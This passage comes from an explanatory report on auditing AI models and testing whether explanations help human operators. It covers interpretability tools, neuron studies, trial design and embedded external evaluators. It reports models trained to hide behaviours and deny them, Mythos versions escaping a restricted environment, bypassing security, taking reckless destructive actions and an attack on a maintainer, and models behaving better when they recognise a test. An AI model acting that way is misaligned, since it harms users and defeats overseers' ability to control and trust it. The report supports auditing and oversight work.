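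Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in a model with the same kind of objective. To their surprise, features for the reward models' biases were active in every conversation the model had as an assistant, even when those biases were irrelevant. Auditors might therefore look for features that are always active when a model acts as an assistant.

A single planted objective is a small sample. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten guesses described the behaviour. It could always chat with the model, and the best results came from tools that had another AI write many varied prompts:

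| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Varied openings that the model has to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations. Real faults are probably more like the behaviours learned from demonstrations, because few models acquire faults from documents that describe those faults.

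Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. It sometimes neglected the tool, couldn't pick out the relevant results, or didn't base a guess on them. The clinicians who saw accurate heat maps of biased models had similar trouble. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger model might have used the tools better.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, predict which edits to a prompt would change a behaviour. They studied faults that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Opus saw the transcript and, in some runs, could also use one of three tools that describe activations, including sparse autoencoders.

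None of the tools improved its predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's output explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6 per cent of cases. All three tools had helped auditors in earlier exercises with planted behaviours, so success in those exercises may overstate a tool's usefulness on ordinary faults. The test excluded interventions, which can answer causal questions more directly.

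### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic now includes evidence from inside a model in its system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests. In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its most capable frontier model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that earlier versions took reckless and unauthorised actions. One escaped from a restricted environment and posted about the exploit on public websites.

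According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the card, features for breaking rules, concealment and manipulation were regularly active during such actions, even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of them. *White-Box Interpretability*, a companion summary, describes how Anthropic searched for more cases with a program that flagged training transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the top 1 per cent. The search found further episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security.

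A feature labeled "concealment" is weaker evidence than its label suggests, because it might also be active when a model reads about concealment or decides against it. Anthropic got better evidence by steering the model. Strengthening directions associated with positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while strengthening those associated with negative emotions made such actions rarer. Anthropic also used a language model trained to describe activations in words. These descriptions may include invented details, so Anthropic relied on them mainly when they mentioned the same concept at several points in a text.

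Anthropic reported in its June card for Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware of crossing a line. If that reading is right, explaining the rules more clearly may not be enough to prevent such actions. The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from behaviour alone when it replayed Mythos 5's attack on a software maintainer.

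A model may behave well because it recognises a test. The institute couldn't solve this problem, but internal evidence could also help here. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) describes how researchers look for signs of test awareness in the model's activations, suppress them and run the test again. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), cites Anthropic's earlier work on this problem with a Claude Sonnet model, in which simple steering worked better than complicated methods.

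Suppose a model breaks its rules in 2 per cent of ordinary trials, and in 6 per cent when testers suppress its awareness of being tested. If suppressing random directions in its internal activations equally strongly leaves the figure at 2 per cent, the ordinary trials probably understate the risk by a factor of three. An assessor needs all three figures to draw this conclusion.

The November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, examined in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), falls short of this standard. Anthropic had an AI investigator examine internal readouts for each audit transcript, and a judge then scored them from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that the readouts connected the model's awareness of being tested to something it chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three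 earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate in the card of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers know that the test results may be distorted but can't correct for it.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed too mixed to interpret. The best-known example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread such examples. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools.

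Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

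Many of the apparently unrelated jobs had a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job, and offers them only as a rough guide.

Other researchers have found supporting evidence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that circuits can be traced directly through neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. One neuron added the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool.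 An automatic description of what activated this neuron didn't mention "John", so a tester who relied on that description would have missed the neuron's effect.

Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in one model at each step, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 models, allowing the same rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold, so an assessor still has far more to read in a larger model.

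These findings should make some checks easier, because neurons are part of the model and testers can label them and switch them off without first training an autoencoder that loses information. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours by comparing a retrained model with its original version. This could be useful to maintainers, who often have both versions.

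Knowing what each neuron does doesn't explain how neurons combine to produce a particular decision. Even if researchers can explain 97 per cent of the neurons in a model with 1.5 million, 45,000 remain unexplained. A mechanism that matters for safety could involve some of those, or it could consist entirely of neurons that look harmless individually.

### What finding nothing is worth

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from circuit tracing for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture for one prompt, and longer to verify it. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would take one person six months to a year of full-time work. AI agents can do much of this work, but someone then has to check their labels.

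This makes a clean result hard to interpret. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that a model contains a harmful mechanism, and d the chance that the audit would detect it. If there are no false alarms, the probability after an audit that finds nothing is:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 10 per cent. If the audit detects 58 per cent of harmful mechanisms, the best rate in *AuditBench*, a clean result lowers the probability to about 4.5 per cent. If it detects 95 per cent, the probability falls to about 0.6 per cent. But nobody knows the detection rate, d, for faults that arise naturally, and a fault that a model hides well may be the hardest to detect. Lindsey and colleagues say that when their methods find no problem, this should only modestly reduce concern that a model is dangerous.

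A positive finding is more useful because testers can check it. If the "mud" neuron is active and switching it off changes the label, they have evidence about that decision even if they understand nothing else in the network.

### Optimists, pragmatists and sceptics

Optimists think a much fuller understanding of models is within reach. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* describes the field's promise as understanding precisely how networks process information and why they produce particular outputs. Cammarata argues that researchers can now study the network directly and use AI agents to run experiments on a large scale. Lindsey and colleagues are more guarded about current tools, but argue that tools for open-ended exploration will matter more as models improve, because the models' mechanisms will be harder to guess in advance.

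Nanda and the Google DeepMind team now take a more pragmatic approach, judging interpretability methods by whether they beat simple alternatives on tasks that matter for safety. They no longer aim to reverse-engineer whole models. *AuditBench* supports this approach, since varied prompts beat every tool for looking inside the models.

Some researchers doubt that the neuron findings change much. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a top model's inner workings.

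Hilton's estimate concerns how a whole model works, while Cammarata's 90 per cent concerns the main functions of single neurons, so the two don't necessarily conflict. The dispute is about how quickly understanding single neurons will lead to understanding whole models. Better predictions of natural behaviour would be strong evidence for the optimists. Karvonen and colleagues provide a suitable test, but they did not try it with descriptions of single neurons.

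## How can an assessor test whether explanations work?

Published experiments can suggest which explanations are promising, but an assessor has to find out whether a particular display helps the crew that will use it. That takes a carefully planned trial that includes genuine system errors. The assessor needs enough access to the system to find those errors, and the developer may be reluctant to give it.

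### Deciding what to test

The assessor should begin by listing who will use the explanations and what each of them has to decide. For the vehicle classifier, the list might look like this:

| Audience | Decision | Test task | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to accept a label | Review photographs during a simulated mission | Wrong labels accepted and right labels rejected |
| Maintainer | Whether to clean the camera, restore the old software or retrain | Diagnose faults that testers have planted | Correct diagnoses and time taken |
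| Commander | Where the unit may use the classifier | Choose among several planned missions | Choices that fit the classifier's measured accuracy |
| Investigator | What led to a particular label | Reconstruct a staged incident from the records | Facts recovered correctly |

A display may do well on one of these tasks and badly on another, so a single verdict on "explainability" would hide useful information.

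Small versions of these tests are worth running while the design can still change. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends examining calibrated trust (trust that matches what the system can do) during development to avoid costly rework. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study of military AI testing by a Washington think tank, recommends placing operators with the developers early. It also warns that a system's learned tactics may improve its performance but hinder its adoption if developers ignore testers' and operators' concerns.

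The assessor also has to define what counts as an explanation. Suppose one version of the screen shows only the label, and the other adds a coloured patch, a confidence figure and a warning about unusual images. If crews do better with the second version, the assessor won't know which addition helped. To test the patch, the two versions should differ only in the patch.

A third version could show a patch copied from a different photograph. If crews accept just as many labels with the copied patch as with the real one, they are probably responding to the presence of a patch rather than to what it highlights. In a separate test that needs no crew, testers can alter photographs and rerun the model to investigate whether the real patch is faithful.

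### Running the trial

Suppose 20 operators are available, and the testers have two sets of 100 photographs with the same mix of terrain, vehicles and classifier errors. Ten operators review set A with patches and set B without them, and the other ten do the reverse. Half of each group starts with the patches. The testers can then compare each operator's results with and without patches, and neither an easier set nor end-of-day tiredness favours one display.

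This design works badly if operators learn something lasting from the patches. An operator who has seen several patches fall on mud may distrust muddy photographs even after the patches are removed. In that case, testers should give the two displays to separate groups, although this requires more operators. Another group should label the photographs without the classifier, to show how many of its mistakes people would have made on their own.

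A classifier with 95 per cent accuracy makes only about five mistakes in 100 photographs, so testers need to add more mistakes. The best ones to add are those the classifier made in earlier tests, shown with the patches it produced at the time. If testers invent a wrong label, they also have to invent a patch for it, which may make the mistake easier to spot than a real patch would. Some photographs should also show things the developers did not plan for, such as harvesters or vehicles under snow.

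Developers should not see these photographs in advance. Under the Department of Defense manual on operational testing, the programme manager and the test organisations appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test datasets.

Crews who see many added errors may become more careful than they would be in service. Testers can check for this by starting some sessions with a long run of correct labels and placing the first error near the end. If crews accept that error more often than they accept the same error in a session full of mistakes, the main trial has probably underestimated over-reliance.

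The operators should have the same training and experience as the people who will receive the system, and work under a realistic load, such as answering the radio, watching a map and deciding within ten seconds. Running part of the trial at a slower pace would show whether the explanations help only when operators have time to spare. Testers can include dangerous failures by using a simulator, and the manual directs them to combine live equipment with simulation for this purpose.

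Some systems are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, proposes treating them like junior doctors. The armed forces would first field the least risky capability under supervision, while the system recorded what it would have done with riskier capabilities. Testers could show operators those recorded decisions, with and without explanations, and nobody would have to act on them.

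The assessor also has to plan for updates, because retraining can change where a classifier makes errors, so that what crews have learned about it no longer holds. The manual requires programmes to set criteria for when a fielded system needs further operational testing, but a full trial after every monthly update would be impractical.

Testers can save work by first running the new version on the old test photographs. If the errors and patches are mostly the same, a short test of whether operators can still predict the classifier may be enough. If not, the testers should repeat the main trial and include operators who used the previous version, because newly trained ones won't have outdated expectations.

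### What to measure

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office advises testers to combine observed behaviour with surveys and interviews, and to link all of them to mission outcomes. Suppose an operator labels 80 per cent of photographs correctly with or without patches, but takes 12 seconds over each photograph with them and nine seconds without. In half an hour, the operator correctly labels 160 of 200 photographs without patches and 120 of 150 with them, so the unit gets 40 fewer correct labels when patches are used.

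A survey might show that operators like the patches anyway, and interviews might show that they take a patch on the vehicle as confirmation that the label is correct. Developers would then know what to fix, which they could not have learned from the mission result alone.

Testers have five main instruments for measuring how well people understand a system and rely on it:

| Instrument | What it measures | What it misses |
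|---|---|---|
| Prediction task | Whether users can tell what the system will do | Whether they will correct it when it is wrong |
| Knowledge test | Whether users know its rules and limits | Whether they remember them under pressure |
| Observed reliance | Which outputs users accept or reject | Their reasons |
| Situation-awareness probe | Whether users know what is going on around them | Whether they make good decisions with that knowledge |
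| TOAST questionnaire | Whether users believe they understand the system and can depend on it | Whether those beliefs are true |

Prediction tasks are easy to design badly. If the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time, operators who know nothing about it can still predict 95 per cent of its labels by naming each vehicle correctly. Testers should therefore use equal numbers of photographs that it labels rightly and wrongly. The same strategy would then score 50 per cent, and a score well above that would be evidence that the operator understands the classifier's weaknesses. Even so, the apartment-price experiments showed that people who predict a model well can be worse at correcting a serious error.

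An assessor testing users' knowledge of the classifier should ask whether it can return "none of these" and what the 66 per cent on the harvester's label means. Questions about the decisions users face are more informative than general ones about neural networks.

Observing how much operators rely on the classifier is the most direct measure, provided testers compare the results with those of the group that works without it. Asking operators for their own answers before they see the classifier's would be a poor substitute for that group, because it would change the behaviour that testers want to measure.

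Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. To measure it, testers can freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask operators which vehicle is closest to the convoy, which of the last five labels is most doubtful, and what the classifier will do when the drone reaches the forest. If operators with patches answer the last two questions better but the first one worse, the patches may be drawing their attention away from the mission. Freezing the simulation interrupts the workload, so some testers instead ask questions over the radio while the task continues and time the answers.

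Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses developed TOAST, the Trust of Automated Systems Test. On a scale from 1 to 7, users rate their agreement with nine statements, four about how well they understand the system and five about its performance. The questionnaire takes only a few minutes, and it is most useful when testers compare the ratings with something they have measured. If operators in the terrain example rate the classifier's performance at 6 both after a session in open country and after one in forest, their trust does not reflect its much lower accuracy in forest. A crew that rates its understanding highly but fails the knowledge test needs more training or a better display.

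### A worked example with 200 outputs

Suppose a simpler classifier labels vehicles only as military or civilian, so an operator who rejects a label chooses the opposite one. Testers show the same 200 outputs, 160 right and 40 wrong, to two groups of operators, only one of which also sees explanations. The rates are the same as in the earlier example with 100 photographs.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
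|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, out of 160 | 144 | 152 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, out of 40 | 24 | 32 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 16 | 8 |
| Correct final labels, out of 200 | 160 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 80% |

The rise of 20 percentage points in over-reliance looks like a large effect, but it depends on only 40 wrong outputs in each group. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates of over-reliance and n as the number of wrong outputs in each group, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase is:

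(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

= 0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.24/40 + 0.16/40) = 0.20 ± 0.196

The true increase could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 40 points. A method better suited to small samples puts the lower end just below zero. Testers could report that the explanations probably increased over-reliance, but not by how much. The fall in under-reliance, from 10 to 5 per cent, is also uncertain. Even with 160 correct outputs in each group, the interval runs from a rise of about one point to a fall of 11 points.

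The formula also assumes that the 40 decisions in each group are independent. This is unlikely if one person makes many of them, because a trusting operator will accept most wrong labels and a suspicious one will reject most. If each operator judges m wrong outputs and one operator's decisions have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ at 0.2, the margin of 20 points becomes about 25 if ten operators judge four wrong outputs each, and 43 if two operators judge 20 each. Adding operators is therefore usually better than giving the same few people more photographs.

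To bring the margin down to ten points, testers would need about 154 independent decisions on wrong outputs in each group. If the classifier were wrong only 5 per cent of the time and testers added no errors, they would have to show each group more than 3,000 outputs. With one output in five wrong, as here, 770 per group would be enough.

The trial contains more errors than the crew will meet in service, so testers can't use its overall accuracy as a forecast. They should instead apply the two rates of reliance to the expected mix of right and wrong outputs. Suppose the classifier is 95 per cent accurate in service. For every 1,000 outputs, explanations would raise the number of wrong labels accepted from 30 to 40 and lower the number of right labels rejected from 95 to about 48. Final accuracy would rise from 87.5 to about 91 per cent.

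The explanations made no difference to accuracy in the trial, but they would then improve it if the operators behaved the same way. The explanations would still do more harm than good if accepting a wrong label were more than about five times as bad as rejecting a right one. In either case, the operators would do worse than the classifier alone, so the unit might want to limit which labels they can override.

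### A checklist for developers' practices

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, has proposed a very different instrument, a set of checklists that measure how well a programme has followed good practice in building its AI system (Pomales and Charnetzki). The test lead completes them with the programme manager and other experts, for the last time just before settling the overall test strategy.

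One checklist covers the detailed requirements that a programme gives its developers. An assessor can use it to check whether end users helped write the requirements and whether the requirements prioritise interpretable and explainable models. It also covers whether the requirements specify logs, ways for users to report bad recommendations, and what the system should do outside its safe limits.

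The answers lead to recommendations for testing. If the programme has documented how to replace the model, an AI expert examines the procedure. If not, testers ask the programme to demonstrate retraining and redeployment during live testing. Testers check hardware against its stated limits if the programme has set any, and otherwise test it until it fails.

This is a sensible way to plan a test, particularly for testers who are new to AI. For example, a missing requirement for logs is much easier to correct before developers build the system. But no item measures how well people perform with the finished product. A programme could prioritise explainable models and still produce the display that raised over-reliance from 60 to 80 per cent. Pomales and Charnetzki were also still looking for partners to validate the recommendations in pilot projects, so a high score is not yet evidence that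 a system will do well in operational testing.

### Getting access in defence

A tester who can only watch the finished screen can run a reliance trial, but will struggle to prepare a good one. The tester needs to run the model on many photographs to find genuine errors, and to know what the training data contained to choose unfamiliar conditions. The tester also needs a way to switch the explanations off and logs of what each operator saw.

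Under the manual, contracts should cover access to the developer's computing environment, software emulations of the system and its safety documentation, as well as the data and models. Porter and colleagues recommend that the government obtain rights to the decision-making software and the data it generates. They report that commercial secrecy had already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for testers. They also want systems to record data about themselves, so that exercises and real missions, as well as formal tests, can provide evidence.

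Testers have to know that a system contains AI before they can negotiate access. Porter and colleagues report that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked programmes to say whether they involved AI. None replied, although the centre had counted several hundred that involved AI. The CNAS study recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new problems for testing or maintenance.

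### Assessors inside AI companies

Contract terms are probably harder to win from a company that sells the same language model to millions of customers. In autumn 2026, two of the largest developers began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. These assessors study the models and the developers' safety practices, not how military crews use explanations, but they can see evidence that a customer can't.

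On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions.

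A developer's redactions can be extensive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and list important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much of the case they can't check.

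By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part, but redacted nothing. They had worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they probably had fewer sensitive details to reveal. An absence of redactions can mean that a company is open, or that the assessors saw very little.

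OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. They will see raw chains of thought, many transcripts from training and testing, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

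Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves the staff, and Transluce accepts no payment for the work.

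Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months examining models during training, testing and internal use. One of their questions is whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about undermining its own controls. Apollo has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the assessments' narrow scopes and the lack of access to internal messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee it has not approved in advance. Von Arx argues that employees help assessors find what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments, that assessors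 can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the scheme well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

The criticism about scope matters because some faults arise long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. An assessor who saw only the finished model could also miss the effect of a penalty on its written reasoning, like the one Google applied by mistake.

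OpenAI's point about standards is also fair. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

A military test team could still use the assessors' findings to choose cases for its own trial. For example, if the assessors found that a model's reasoning often omitted the influence of documents it had read, the team could include misleading documents and count how often the crew noticed. Before relying on the assessors' report, the team should check what the developer redacted and whether the assessors examined the version the crew will use.
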